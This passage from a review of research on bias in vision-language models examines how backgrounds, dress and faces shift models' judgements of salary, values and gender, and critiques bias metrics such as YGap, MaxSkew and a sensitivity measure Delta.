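| Household income | 3 (low, middle and high) | 7,497 | 2,499 |

The photographs of homes come from Dollar Street, the collection that Song used to predict household consumption.

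Inserting a person into a photograph can easily spoil the person or the background, so the researchers used two automatic checks. They compared CLIP embeddings to make sure the image still resembled both the person and the place. They also removed the person and asked a large model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, to identify the setting. If it was wrong, they discarded the image and tried again. This makes the settings unusually easy to recognise, particularly for models in the same family, such as the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the five open models they tested.

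One test asked the models to suggest a salary for the person. The researchers subtracted the average suggestion for each person across all settings, and then averaged the remaining differences for each setting:

$$D_c = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\left(X_{s,c} - \bar{X}_s\right),$$

where $X_{s,c}$ is the salary suggested for the person in set $s$ when they appear in setting $c$, $\bar{X}_s$ is that person's average, and $|S|$ is the number of sets. If a model suggests $52,000 for a man in a church, $50,000 in a temple and $48,000 in a mosque, his average is $50,000 and the mosque's difference is −$2,000. A model that ignored the background would have a difference of zero everywhere.

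Thoughtworks reports that backgrounds influenced the salaries and rents the models suggested, but that the effect of the same background varied unpredictably between models. If all the models had learned the same widespread stereotype about, say, Muslims and pay, their suggestions should have moved in the same direction.

Salary suggestions are also hard to interpret. Pay is lower in India than in Germany, so a model that suggests different salaries for the two countries may be estimating local wages without assuming anything about the person's nationality. Country also confounds comparisons between religious settings if the photographs of mosques mostly come from poorer countries than those of churches.

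Some backgrounds also made models much more likely to refuse to answer. A model whose refusals depend on the background is using the background as a cue. Thoughtworks notes that refusals can lower a model's score for toxic language and so hide a bias.

### Separating a response to the setting from random variation

A model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers can differ between two pictures for that reason alone. This became important when the same researchers, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), asked models what values the people in the pictures hold. For *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, they collected 4.8 million lists of moral, ethical and political values from six main models and three other sizes of one of them.

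They measured how much the lists changed with the setting using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If a model lists "honesty, family, charity" for a woman in a church and "honesty, family, discipline" for the same woman in a temple, the lists share two of four distinct words, so the overlap is 0.5. Sensitivity is one minus the overlap, which is also 0.5 here.

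LLaVA scored highest on this measure, with 0.79 for ethical values across religious settings compared with 0.60 for Qwen2.5-VL, but it hardly responded to the setting. Howard and colleagues measured how much each model's lists varied when the setting stayed the same. This random variation accounted for at least 98% of the apparent sensitivity of LLaVA and another model, Molmo, and for almost none of Qwen2.5-VL's.

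The models differed partly because of how the researchers ran them. LLaVA and Molmo chose words with considerable randomness and Qwen2.5-VL with almost none, so Qwen's lists would have varied very little within one setting in any case. Even without randomness, a model's output can still change with irrelevant differences between two pictures, such as the lighting or where the person stands. Other results, however, suggest that Qwen2.5-VL responded to the religion of the place. It listed more values related to care when people were shown in churches, and more related to loyalty and sanctity when they were shown in Hindu temples and Shinto shrines.

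A model may also recognise a cue without using it. LLaVA and Molmo identified the religious setting correctly between 52% and 58% of the time, far above the 17% expected from guessing among six, but they listed nearly the same kinds of values in every setting.

The prompts in this study instructed the models to answer "based on the depicted religious context", or on the national or socioeconomic context. A model that changes its answer when the building changes is therefore partly following instructions, so these results are weaker evidence than the salary suggestions of what models would do without such instructions.

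Qwen3.6-27B, the newest of the six main models, made some of the sharpest distinctions. Howard and colleagues scored the listed values using a dictionary of words that express warmth or competence. For ethical values, the model's warmth score was 0.93 for people in churches and 0.52 for the same people in Hindu temples. Its warmth score was also higher in low-income homes than in high-income ones (0.71 versus 0.43), while its competence score was lower (0.24 versus 0.31).

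### Do the judgements match what groups report?

Because the people in the images were generated, Howard and colleagues compared the models' answers with averages for religious and income groups from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries in its latest wave. In the survey, people with lower incomes express more respect for authority, for example through more confidence in the army and the police. All six models instead attributed more respect for authority to people in richer homes.

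The correlations between the models' ranking of the three income levels and the survey's ranged from −0.33 to −0.83. With only three levels to rank, a single correlation can easily be negative by chance, so the agreement among the six models is better evidence than any one figure. But the six results come from the same pictures, so they are less independent than results from six separate experiments.

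The researchers replaced the pictures with written descriptions of the setting to check whether the pictures had caused the mismatch. The average correlation for the four models with usable answers weakened from −0.54 to −0.18. Some of the association between wealth and authority therefore seems to come from what the models had learned about language, and seeing a richer home strengthened it. For religion, Qwen2.5-VL's average correlation with the survey fell from 0.41 to 0.04 without the picture. Results for national settings depended less on the picture, and naming the country alone sometimes produced a better match.

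These comparisons concern groups, so even a model that matched the survey perfectly would often be wrong about an individual, because many poor people distrust the police. The person in the picture may also not belong to the group, as when a tourist is photographed in a mosque or a cleaner in an expensive home.

The effect of a setting also depended on the person's apparent race. Howard and colleagues measured how often each model ranked two income levels in the same order as the survey. Random guessing would score 0.50. Gemma 3 scored 0.85 for Black people and 0.19 for Middle Eastern people in the same three kinds of home. Four of the six models scored well below 0.50 for Middle Eastern people.

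The researchers suggest that these models may attribute faith, family and deference to Middle Eastern people whatever their homes look like. That explanation would fit a score near 0.50 better than Gemma 3's 0.19, which means the model usually ranked the income levels in reverse, though possibly by tiny margins. Poor image quality is an unlikely cause, because the pictures of Middle Eastern people resembled their originals slightly more closely than those of any other group.

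### Questions to which the change should be irrelevant

Salary and wealth have some connection with clothes and homes, so Zhao and Yamasaki (2025), in *Exploring Fairness across Fine-Grained Attributes in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to ask about something unrelated to the feature they changed. In one example, they showed the models a modern and a traditional living room and asked how environmentally conscious the residents were. They reason that interior style is unrelated to environmental consciousness, so a fair model should give the same answers for both rooms.

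The researchers used GPT-4o to suggest features that might bias a model, and selected 378 in five categories. For each feature, GPT-4o wrote five questions and a pair of descriptions that differed only in that feature, and an image generator made five pictures from each description. GPT-4o then judged whether a model's answers differed between the two sets of pictures. The table gives the share of cases in which the answers did not differ.

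| Model | Demography | Culture | Geography | Behaviour | Aesthetics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 0.659 | 0.545 | 0.483 | 0.569 | 0.493 |
| GPT-4o | 0.512 | 0.396 | 0.411 | 0.471 | 0.424 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.605 | 0.490 | 0.429 | 0.483 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.560 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.469 | 0.507 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.528 | 0.518 | 0.511 | 0.480 | 0.484 |

All five models were most consistent when a demographic feature changed. For o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, consistency was 0.659 for demography and 0.483 for geography, which includes features such as weather and crowds. For LLaVA, the gap between the two was only 0.017, which could easily be chance. Zhao and Yamasaki conclude that cultural, environmental and behavioural features influence models more than demographic ones.

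The main objection is that the paired pictures differ in more than the intended feature. The researchers generated each picture from its own description, whereas Kolli's team edited one picture to make the other. Pictures generated from "a street in the rain" and "a street in the sun" may also show different buildings and people. A change of weather or crowd density probably alters more of a picture than a change in one person's gender, so the lower consistency for geography could simply mean that those pairs are less alike.

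Small groups of pictures add random variation. If a model answers "yes" for 60% of pictures, whichever description they come from, the number of "yes" answers in two groups of five will still differ by two or more about a third of the time. Comparing two groups generated from the same description would show how much of the inconsistency is random, but the researchers report no such baseline. Without one, it is hard to say whether o1's score of 0.659 for demography reflects any bias.

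Models may also refuse to answer more often in some categories than in others. Developers have trained models to be careful about race and gender, and Zhao and Yamasaki count a refusal as an answer. A model that refuses to answer for both groups therefore counts as consistent, even if it would have treated them differently had it answered. If demographic pictures lead to more of these refusals, the refusals would raise the score for demography.

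Another weakness is that GPT-4o suggested the features, wrote the questions and judged the answers, and was also one of the models tested. Some of the features may also be relevant to the questions. A large house with classic furniture might be harder to insulate, for example, so a guess about its owners' environmental habits could reasonably change with the style.

### Whether dress and setting outweigh demographic features

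Together, the four studies support a narrower conclusion than Zhao and Yamasaki's. Large differences in clothing can affect a model's judgement more than gender or ethnicity does, at least in the pictures that Kolli and colleagues used. Their results don't show that ordinary differences in clothing matter more than age or body type. Because the pictures show faces on a white background, the results also can't be used to compare the effect of the setting with the effects of these other features.

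The evidence about settings is weaker on this point. Cultural Counterfactuals shows that changing the place can change how models judge the same person, but its published comparisons don't measure the effect of moving someone from a church to a mosque on the same scale as the effect of changing their race. The results for Middle Eastern people suggest that one overall ranking of these effects might not mean much anyway, because the effect of a richer home depends on who appears in it. Zhao and Yamasaki compare settings with demographic features directly, but their pairs of pictures don't isolate the feature well enough to settle the question.

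Zhao and Yamasaki don't have a separate category for dress either. They count cultural clothing as culture, and clothing colour and make-up style as aesthetics, so their results neither confirm nor contradict those of Kolli and colleagues.

The ranking also depends on what the model judges. Clothes have a large effect on whether it judges a person "wealthy or poor" and almost none on "honest or fraudulent". When students in the clothing experiment judged a person's race, the face mattered far more than the clothes. None of the four studies of models measures how changing only the clothes affects guesses about race, religion or nationality, and we can't infer the size of that effect from the large effect on judgements of wealth.

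To settle the ranking, researchers could take the same photographs, change the face in one version, the clothes in another and the room in a third, and ask models the same questions about each. They would also need to repeat the questions about the unedited photographs to subtract the random variation in the answers.

### Larger and newer models

Most of the models in these studies are open and fairly small. Kolli and colleagues tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters, and Howard and colleagues got usable answers only from models with up to 38 billion. Zhao and Yamasaki included four closed models that were strong in early 2025 but are now old.

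Comparisons within model families give mixed results. In *StylisticBias*, Gemma 4's judgments shifted less than Gemma 3's, and 42% less on questions about wealth and appearance. Kolli and colleagues link smaller effects to larger models, but the Gemma 4 model they used has about 4 billion active parameters, compared with 12 billion for Gemma 3, so its newer training is a more likely explanation than its size.

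Newer models don't always show smaller effects. The reversed association between income and respect for authority was stronger in Qwen3.6-27B (a correlation of −0.83) than in the older and smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B (−0.50). Howard and colleagues found no clear trend in how well the answers matched the surveys across four sizes of InternVL3, from 1 to 38 billion parameters, and the reversal appeared at every size.

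More capable models might respond more to dress and setting, because a model can react to a mosque only if it recognises one. Thoughtworks reports that larger models within a family generally recognise the settings better and give more reproducible answers. LLaVA-1.5, the weakest model in Zhao and Yamasaki's test, was the most consistent when geography changed, perhaps because it recognised fewer cues. Tests on weak models could therefore underestimate the effect of these cues on stronger ones.

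Stronger models may also decline to make such judgements. Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90% of the time when Howard and colleagues asked about a person's values. That may well be the best response, since a picture of someone in a temple reveals little about their politics. But the setting might still influence a model's answers to other questions, such as what salary it suggests for the person.

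## Whether a gender bias score measures a response to gender

Most published gender bias scores come from ordinary photographs, in which clothes and places differ along with the people. Researchers ask a model the same questions about pictures labelled "man" or "woman" and compare the answers. If the model answers "yes" more often for one group, they usually conclude that it responds to gender. This conclusion doesn't follow if the men and women also appear in different settings, because the model may be responding to those instead.

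### A gap with no response to gender

Suppose a model has to say whether the person in a picture is competent. It answers "yes" for 80% of pictures taken in offices and 50% of those taken elsewhere, whatever the person's gender. If 70% of the men's pictures and 40% of the women's show offices, the overall shares of "yes" answers are

$$\text{men: } 0.7\times 80\% + 0.3\times 50\% = 71\%, \qquad \text{women: } 0.4\times 80\% + 0.6\times 50\% = 62\%.$$

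The result is a gap of 9 percentage points, even though replacing every man in the pictures with a woman would not change the model's answers. Using equal numbers of pictures of men and women would not remove the gap, because it is a difference between percentages.

A gender bias score can also miss a real response to gender. Suppose a second model responds to men in the same way but answers "yes" 9 points more often for women in both settings.

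| Share of "yes" answers | Men, office | Women, office | Men, elsewhere | Women, elsewhere | Men, overall | Women, overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model that ignores gender | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 71% | 62% |
| Model that favours women | 80% | 89% | 50% | 59% | 71% | 71% |

The second model has no overall gap because men appear in more office pictures, which offsets its preference for women. Comparing men and women within each setting correctly shows no difference for the first model and a difference of 9 points in favour of women for the second.

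This comparison works only if someone has recorded the setting of every picture and both genders appear in each setting. The setting categories can also be too coarse. If the men's offices tend to have city views and the women's tend to have filing cabinets, comparing only office pictures still doesn't fully separate gender from background.

Something like the second case seems to occur in videos made by Sora, OpenAI's video generator. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) reports a test of whether videos of doctors resemble videos of men more than videos of women. The effect size was −0.04, close to zero. The researchers then compared the doctors with videos of male doctors and female doctors, and it rose above 0.8, which is large by convention. They think the doctors' work clothes had masked the association.

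### The causal diagram and the four benchmarks

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, by Yusuke Hirota's team, examines the problem for vision-language models. It starts from a diagram linking gender (G), other features of the picture such as objects and background (B), and the model's output (O). An arrow from G to O represents the response that a bias score is supposed to measure. A second route runs from G through B to O, and in the office example the first model's whole gap comes from this route.

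The arrow from G to B stands for whatever made the men's and women's pictures differ, including who took them and how they were collected. It doesn't mean that being a man causes the background to be a city view.

To check that this arrow exists, Hirota's team trained classifiers to guess the gender label from one kind of information at a time, much as Meister and colleagues did for COCO and OpenImages. For colour, they shrank each picture to 8 by 8 pixels. For lighting, they used a similarly coarse grid of brightness values. For objects, they used a list from a detector, and for background, they blacked out the person. They used four benchmarks with human gender labels and left out pictures of several people.

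| Benchmark | Source of the pictures | Women | Men | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO-gender | COCO | 1,568 | 3,156 | 56.3% | 51.0% | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| FACET | Segment Anything | 7,009 | 21,776 | 57.0% | 49.9% | 70.6% | 62.1% |
| MIAP | OpenImages | 1,459 | 4,501 | 57.5% | 51.7% | 73.3% | 58.3% |
| PHASE | Conceptual Captions | 4,031 | 6,831 | 68.0% | 60.1% | 81.3% | 66.3% |

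The last four columns give the share of correct guesses on sets with equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would score 50%. Lighting reveals almost nothing about gender except in PHASE. Objects reveal the most, though the lists may again include items of dress.

### Two bias scores

For models that answer in text, the researchers used the gap in "yes" answers, which they call YGap. They asked six models 81 questions about each person's personality, skills and suitability for various jobs, such as "Is the person in this image selfish?" The models could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". The score is

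$$\text{YGap} = \frac{Y_m}{N_m} - \frac{Y_w}{N_w},$$

where $N_m$ and $N_w$ are the numbers of answers about men's and women's pictures, and $Y_m$ and $Y_w$ are how many of those answers are "yes". It is simply the men's share of "yes" answers minus the women's. The first model in the office example has a YGap of 0.71 − 0.62 = 0.09.

CLIP and similar models don't answer questions, so the researchers used them to search for pictures. They gave five such models texts like "a photo of a doctor" and took the 1,000 closest pictures from a set with equal numbers of men and women. The score, MaxSkew, measures how far the results depart from an even split:

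$$\text{MaxSkew@}k = \max_{g}\; \log\frac{\phi_{g,q}(k)}{1/2}.$$

Here $\phi_{g,q}(k)$ is the share of the top $k$ pictures for text $q$ that have gender label $g$. If 600 of the 1,000 pictures show men, the score is log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18. The score would be the same if 600 showed women.

A program that can't respond to gender can still get a high MaxSkew. In *Balancing the Picture*, Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) built one that uses only COCO's captions, with words such as "man" and "her" replaced by neutral ones. It ranks captions by how many distinctive words they share with the search text. Its MaxSkew on the top 25 results was 0.29, compared with 0.28 for CLIP and 0.15 for random ranking. For example, a search for a skateboarder finds captions about skateboarding, which in COCO mostly belong to pictures of men.

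Random ranking scores above zero because 25 pictures rarely split evenly. This matters less for Hirota's team, who used the top 1,000.

### What happened when the pictures changed

The classifiers show that men's and women's pictures differ. To test whether the models respond to those differences, Hirota's team edited the pictures and calculated the bias scores again. They shifted the hue or the brightness slightly, blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, or blurred everything except the person. Their sensitivity measure is

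$$\Delta = 100\times\left|\frac{M-M'}{M}\right|,$$

where $M$ is the bias score on the original pictures and $M'$ the score on the edited ones.

The table shows the changes for the mildest version of each edit. The medians are calculated from the published results for every combination of model and benchmark.

| Edit | Text-answering models, median | Largest | CLIP-type models, median | Largest |
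| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness shifted | 2% | 6% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Hue shifted | 3% | 23% | 0.8% | 1% |
| 10% of objects blacked out | 19% | 49% | 13% | 22% |
| Background blurred | 20% | 175% | 13% | 43% |

The stronger edits changed scores by up to 203% for text-answering models and 51% for CLIP-type ones. Blurring the background of one picture also changed LLaVA-1.5's answer from "no" to "yes" on whether the person could become a salesperson. Only one of SigLIP's top ten pictures for "a photo of an unkind person" remained in the top ten after blurring.

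The researchers conclude that current evaluations capture responses to these other features "rather than actual gender bias". The experiment shows that the models use objects and backgrounds as cues. But using these cues produces a gender gap only if those that raise "yes" answers are more common for one gender, and Δ doesn't measure how much of the gap arises this way.

### What a 175% change amounts to

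Δ is a relative change, so the same change in points produces a larger Δ when the original score is small. The 175% comes from mPLUG-Owl3 on COCO-gender. It said "yes" 0.92 percentage points more often for women in the original pictures and 2.53 points more often with blurred backgrounds, a change of 1.6 points. Qwen2-VL's gap on PHASE grew from 3.82 to 4.92 points, a change of 1.1 points but a Δ of only 29%.

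The measure also doesn't show the direction of a change. Δ is 165% both when a gap moves from 2 points in favour of men to 1.3 in favour of women and when it grows from 2 points to 5.3.

Hirota's team partly addressed this problem by leaving out 5 of the 24 combinations of text-answering model and benchmark, where the original gap was below half a point, and by publishing the scores from which they calculated Δ. In all 19 remaining combinations, the gap favoured the same gender after every edit, and the largest change was only about 2.1 points. The edits therefore change the estimated size of the gap, sometimes a great deal, but they reverse its direction only among the excluded near-zero scores.

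The 43% figure is also less dramatic in absolute terms. It comes from the smallest version of CLIP on PHASE, where average MaxSkew rose from 0.180 to 0.250. This is roughly equivalent to the more common gender's share of the search results rising from 60% to 64%. These averages imply a change of 38%, not 43%, probably because the researchers calculated the changes before averaging.

The YGap scores are small partly because each is an average of the gaps on all 81 questions. If a model says "yes" to "mechanic" only for men and to "nurse" only for women, the two gaps cancel out. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (Girrbach, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the underlying test, avoided this by counting the questions on which a model treated men and women significantly differently. By that count, InternVL2-8B was biased on more than 80%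 of occupations. Its successor, InternVL-2.5-8B, has a YGap of 0.00 on FACET. The models and pictures differ, but cancellation could explain much of the difference in results.

Hirota's team also report that edits changed which models looked least biased. On FACET, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased of the five models they ranked to the second most biased when they blacked out objects. But its original gap was 0.65 points, compared with 0.68 and 0.72 for the next two models. The scores have no margins of error, so it isn't clear that these three models differed before the edit.

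### Whether blurring does more than hide the setting

In the office example, blurring the backgrounds would make offices harder to tell from other places, so the first model's gap should shrink. In the experiment, the mildest blur widened the gap in 11 of the 19 combinations for text-answering models and narrowed it in 8. It raised the average MaxSkew in all 20 combinations for CLIP-type models.

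The backgrounds may have been masking a response to gender, as in the second row of the office table. Alternatively, blurring the background may make the person stand out, so the model responds more strongly to their face, body and clothes. In either case, it would be wrong to conclude that the original gaps came mainly from the background.

In CLIP-type models, blacking out 10% of objects instead lowered the average score in all 20 combinations. This fits the idea that gendered objects had inflated the scores. But black patches may also make every picture harder to match to a text, which would weaken any response to gender too. Some patches may have covered clothes or part of the person.

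The researchers give a mathematical reason to treat a large Δ as a sign that gender and setting are correlated. The probability of an output $o$ for gender $g$ is an average over the possible features $b$, weighted by how often each appears with that gender:

$$P(o\mid g)=\sum_b P(b\mid g)\,P(o\mid g,b).$$

If men and women appear with the same features, the weights $P(b\mid g)$ are the same for both. The researchers then assume that an edit keeps the overall distribution of features the same, so the outputs, and therefore the gap, should hardly change.

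That assumption is reasonable for a small random shift in hue, because the edited pictures have a similar range of colours to the originals. But it doesn't hold for blurring, which replaces nearly all the sharp backgrounds with blurred ones. Suppose men and women appear in the same places, and a model says "yes" for 55% of the men and 52% of the women. If blurring draws attention to the person and the figures become 57% and 51%, the gap doubles and Δ is 100%, even though the men's and women's settings didn't differ.

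To guard against side effects, Hirota's team avoided image generators, which might add stereotypes of their own, and tried each edit at three strengths. They also showed people strongly edited pictures, and the people's answers matched the original gender labels at least 99.5% of the time. The edits therefore didn't hide the person's gender from human viewers, but they may still have changed how the models processed the person.

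Lighting served as a comparison, and its small effect shows that not every edit changes the scores much. But the brightness edits were much gentler than the others. Even the strongest changed brightness by at most 30 units on a scale of 0 to 255, whereas the mildest blur had a radius of 10 pixels and covered the whole background. Larger changes in lighting can affect models. When Hausladen and colleagues varied the lighting on synthetic faces, CLIP's judgements changed about as much as when they varied age.

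Research on text models shows why a gender edit should be compared with an equally strong edit that leaves gender unchanged. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical questions. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when the patient's gender was changed, and 14.1% of the time when one sentence was reworded without changing its meaning. Alone, the 14.9% figure would look like evidence of gender bias.

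Yang and colleagues recommend comparing each edit with a harmless one that changes a similar amount of text. With this stricter test, they still found a clear effect of gender when models guessed people's occupations from biographies. For photographs, a researcher could blur the backgrounds in a set where men and women appear in the same places. Any change in the gap would show the effect of blurring alone.

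The existing results allow a rougher check, because Hirota's team applied the same edits to all four benchmarks. If the correlation between gender and setting drives the changes, the same blur should change scores most on PHASE, where the background best predicts gender. For CLIP-type models it does, by an average of 26% on PHASE and between 9% and 13% on the others. Similarly, the strongest brightness edit changed one CLIP model's score by 13% on PHASE, the only benchmark where lighting predicts gender well, and by less than 2% on the rest.

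Models that answer in text don't follow this pattern. Their average change from the mildest blur was smallest on PHASE, at 17%, compared with 29% to 79% on the other datasets. This is partly because their original gaps were larger on PHASE, so the same absolute change is a smaller percentage. The evidence that gendered settings distort the scores is therefore stronger for CLIP-type models than for models that answer in text.

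### Keeping the background and changing the person

Keeping the background fixed isolates the response to the person more directly. Smith and colleagues used an image editor to make two versions of each of 3,973 COCO scenes, one with a man and one with a woman, changing only the region containing the person. CLIP's MaxSkew for the top 25 results was 0.27 on the original photographs and 0.23 on the edited pairs, where gender no longer varied with the background.

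Smith and colleagues conclude that measured gender bias "can largely be attributed" to features such as the background, but judging by their numbers, the role of these features seems smaller. The bias score fell from 0.27 to 0.23, which means the more common gender's share of the results fell from roughly 66% to 63%. If CLIP had ignored the person, both versions of a scene would have matched the search text about equally well, and the results would have been split almost evenly between the genders.

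The remaining score still reflects more than gender. The editor could change clothes and hair along with the face, and might leave different flaws in the men's and women's versions. But *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found gender gaps when only faces were edited, so differences in setting can't explain every gap.

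The gender-blind program shows that a score of 0.28 can arise without any response to gender, so the score alone can't establish one. This is compatible with the results from the edited pairs, which show that CLIP does respond to the person.

### Reporting sensitivity beside the score

Hirota's team doubt that anyone can build a benchmark in which gender is unrelated to everything else in the picture. Nobody can label every colour and background to balance them, and removing everything correlated with gender might also remove information that a model legitimately needs. The team therefore recommend publishing the average Δ beside every bias score.

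In their example, one model has a YGap of 0.05 and a Δ of 10%, and another has a YGap of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%. They call the first "more reliably unbiased". But changes of those sizes would put the first model's gap between 0.045 and 0.055 and the second's between 0.015 and 0.045, so the second's gap is less certain but never larger than the first's.

They also suggest combining the two numbers into one:

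$$\beta = \text{Bias}\times(1+\alpha\Delta),$$

where α sets how much stability counts. If Δ is written as a fraction and α is 1, the first model scores 0.055 and the second 0.045, so the second looks better. The order matches the researchers' own judgement only if α is above 2. The formula also penalises a model equally whether its gap grows or shrinks after an edit. Publishing the scores before and after each edit, with their signs, would be more informative than β.

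Reporting Δ alongside a bias score would still be better than reporting the score alone. A large Δ indicates that the score depends on features other than the person, although it doesn't measure how much of the gap those features caused. A small Δ is only weak evidence against such dependence, because the edit may have missed the feature that matters. For example, blurring the background doesn't alter the suit a person is wearing.

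### What to ask of a published score

Interpreting a gender bias score requires knowing what the pictures show. Girrbach and colleagues recognised that if a model attributed more skills to people in suits, and more of the men wore suits, the result could look like gender bias. They cropped the pictures to the person and used another model to remove any that revealed a job. Hirota's team used whole pictures because models are usually given whole scenes in practice. Their results therefore don't show how much backgrounds affected Girrbach's test, in which cropping had removed most of the background.

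It also helps to know whether the researchers compared men and women in similar settings, and what a system that can't detect gender would score on the same pictures. The caption-ranking program provides this baseline for searches of COCO. For yes-or-no questions, a researcher could hide the person and ask the model about the rest of the scene. Any remaining gap between pictures of men and women would have to come from the setting, though hiding the person might change the model's behaviour in other ways.

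The average can hide large differences between questions, so readers need the gap for each question, with its margin of error. If a model answers "yes" to a question half the time, chance alone would typically shift the gap between COCO-gender's 1,568 women and 3,156 men by about 1.5 points. Averaging over 81 questions reduces this variation, but less than it would if each question used different photographs.

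Refusals can hide a bias here too, because a model that hardly ever says "yes" to anyone has a YGap close to zero. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a sample of 300 prompts from Girrbach's test. The models refused to answer or said "unsure" between 71% and 98% of the time, with GPT-5 at 97%.

### What researchers have done since

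The benchmarks remain in use. For example, *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) evaluates a bias-reduction method on FACET and COCO, using perceived gender labels.

Hirota and colleagues (2026) cite the earlier findings but change the test instead of reporting Δ. They attach a close-up of a face, tell the model that the photo shows the user, and ask for something unrelated, such as a short story about an imaginary person. None of the models they checked refused. They then compare the jobs, education and personalities of the characters in stories written for men and women. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100 (the largest possible difference), GPT-5 scored 14.5 and InternVL3.5-14B scored 48.0.

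These scores may also be above zero for a model that ignores the photograph. The researchers score each job or other attribute and then average the results. A job that appears in only one story counts as completely one-sided, so rare jobs would raise the average unless the researchers left them out. Comparing stories for two random groups of men would show how large this effect is.

Hirota and colleagues tested whether backgrounds still matter by replacing the close-ups with COCO photographs. The vocabulary of the stories changed less than that of picture descriptions. This is a weak test because a description ought to change when the picture does, and it doesn't measure whether the gap between men and women changed. Close-ups remove most of the setting but still show hairstyles, make-up and collars, so different stories for men and women could be partly a response to dress.

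## Whether dress is a confounder or part of gender and race

Suppose a model suggests a salary of $60,000 for a man in a suit and $48,000 for a woman in a cardigan. Many researchers would call this a poor test of gender bias because the two people are also dressed differently. They treat dress as a confounder and would put both people in the same clothes. Some philosophers and legal scholars would object that clothes are part of what it is to be seen as a woman. If so, dressing both people alike removes part of what the researcher wanted to measure. The same disagreement arises over ethnic and religious dress.

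The objection depends on a distinction between causing something and constituting it. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) explain in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, a thrown rock causes a window to break, whereas hydrogen atoms are part of what makes water water. On the constitutive view, dress is more like a part of gender than a cause of it.

### Changing only the face

Chen and colleagues make the best case for holding dress fixed. They chose eight real photographs for each of six occupations: chief executive, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook. They used an image editor to give the person in each photograph ten different faces, one for each combination of two genders and five racial groups (Asian, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern and White), which produced 480 pictures. They instructed the editor to keep the clothes, body, pose and background the same, so any difference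 between a model's answers about two versions should come from the face.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the edits stayed on the face by measuring how much the pictures changed. The average difference was 0.141 inside the face area and 0.022 outside it. If these are averages per pixel, the check is less reassuring for photographs in which the face is small. When a face fills a tenth of the picture, the total change is larger outside the face than inside it, although the change outside is spread thinly and may be mostly harmless noise.

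The instructions also allowed changes to hair and accessories where a new face would otherwise look unnatural, and some edits altered the collar or neckline. Styled hair and accessories are part of dress, so the comparison between men and women involves dress as well as faces.

In the main test, the researchers showed a model two versions of the same photograph and asked which person seemed to earn more, seemed better educated, or would be more comfortable to approach for directions. They asked each question with the pair in both orders and discarded the comparison if the model refused to answer or changed its choice. They discarded 19.2% of the comparisons overall and 35% of those about approaching a stranger, mostly because of refusals.

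Models favoured men on income and women on approachability, which the researchers call perceived safety. On income, they often chose White men and rarely Black women. The table shows how strongly the models preferred one group to another, measured as the share of comparisons won by the group chosen more often in each pair, averaged over all 45 pairs of groups.

| Model | Higher income | Better educated | More comfortable to approach |
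| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88% | 75% | 79% |

Random choices would give averages below 60%. Chen and colleagues don't report these figures for the fifth model, DeepSeek-VL2, which tended to repeat the same answer in another test.

### How much the face matters

These percentages look large partly because the models had to choose one person over the other. If a model would estimate $70,100 for the man and $70,000 for the woman, it would pick the man every time. The prompt also instructed models to approximate how people might judge others, even if those judgements were stereotyped. A model that picks a White man over a Black woman may therefore be reporting a stereotype that it would not apply when suggesting a salary.

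The other two tests are closer to ordinary use, and their results are weaker. In one, models saw a single picture and chose a salary bracket or a level of education. The four models with usable answers put men in higher salary brackets on average. But when the researchers allowed for the small number of photographs, the gender gap was clearly different from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, and the race gap was in four. GPT-5 rated women as better educated in this test, although it had favoured men in the paired test.

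In the last test, models received a short biography with the portrait and recommended a salary as a hiring manager would. Llama's recommendations varied with race (*p* < 0.001 across all occupations). GPT-5's showed borderline evidence of an effect of race (*p* = 0.055) and no evidence of an effect of gender (*p* = 0.35), and neither effect was significant for Gemini. Chen and colleagues point out that effects in opposite directions can cancel out when occupations are combined, but only one of GPT-5's 18 tests within single occupations was significant, about what chance would produce.

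The study still refutes the idea that models respond only to clothes and backgrounds, at least for race. The models' choices changed when the faces changed, even though the clothes stayed nearly the same. Hair may explain some of the gender effect. In a small follow-up that allowed no changes to hairstyle, make-up, facial hair or accessories, the salary gap between men's and women's faces was no longer reliably different from zero. But with only 36 pictures of each gender, the follow-up could easily have missed a real gap.

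### The argument against holding dress fixed

Face-only editing resembles a well-known way of testing employers. In a 2004 experiment, researchers sent out résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more calls for interviews. In a 2020 ruling on sex discrimination, the US Supreme Court described a similar test, which changes one factor and checks whether the result changes.

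Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the main argument against this reasoning in order to answer it. They state it for race and say that it applies equally to gender. For gender it runs as follows:

1. A person suffers direct gender discrimination only if their gender causes them to be treated worse.
2. Gender can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular, meaning that one can change gender alone and trace what follows.
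3. Gender is socially constructed. It consists partly in norms about matters such as dress and work, so nobody can change it and leave those matters as they were.
4. Causal models therefore can't represent gender discrimination.

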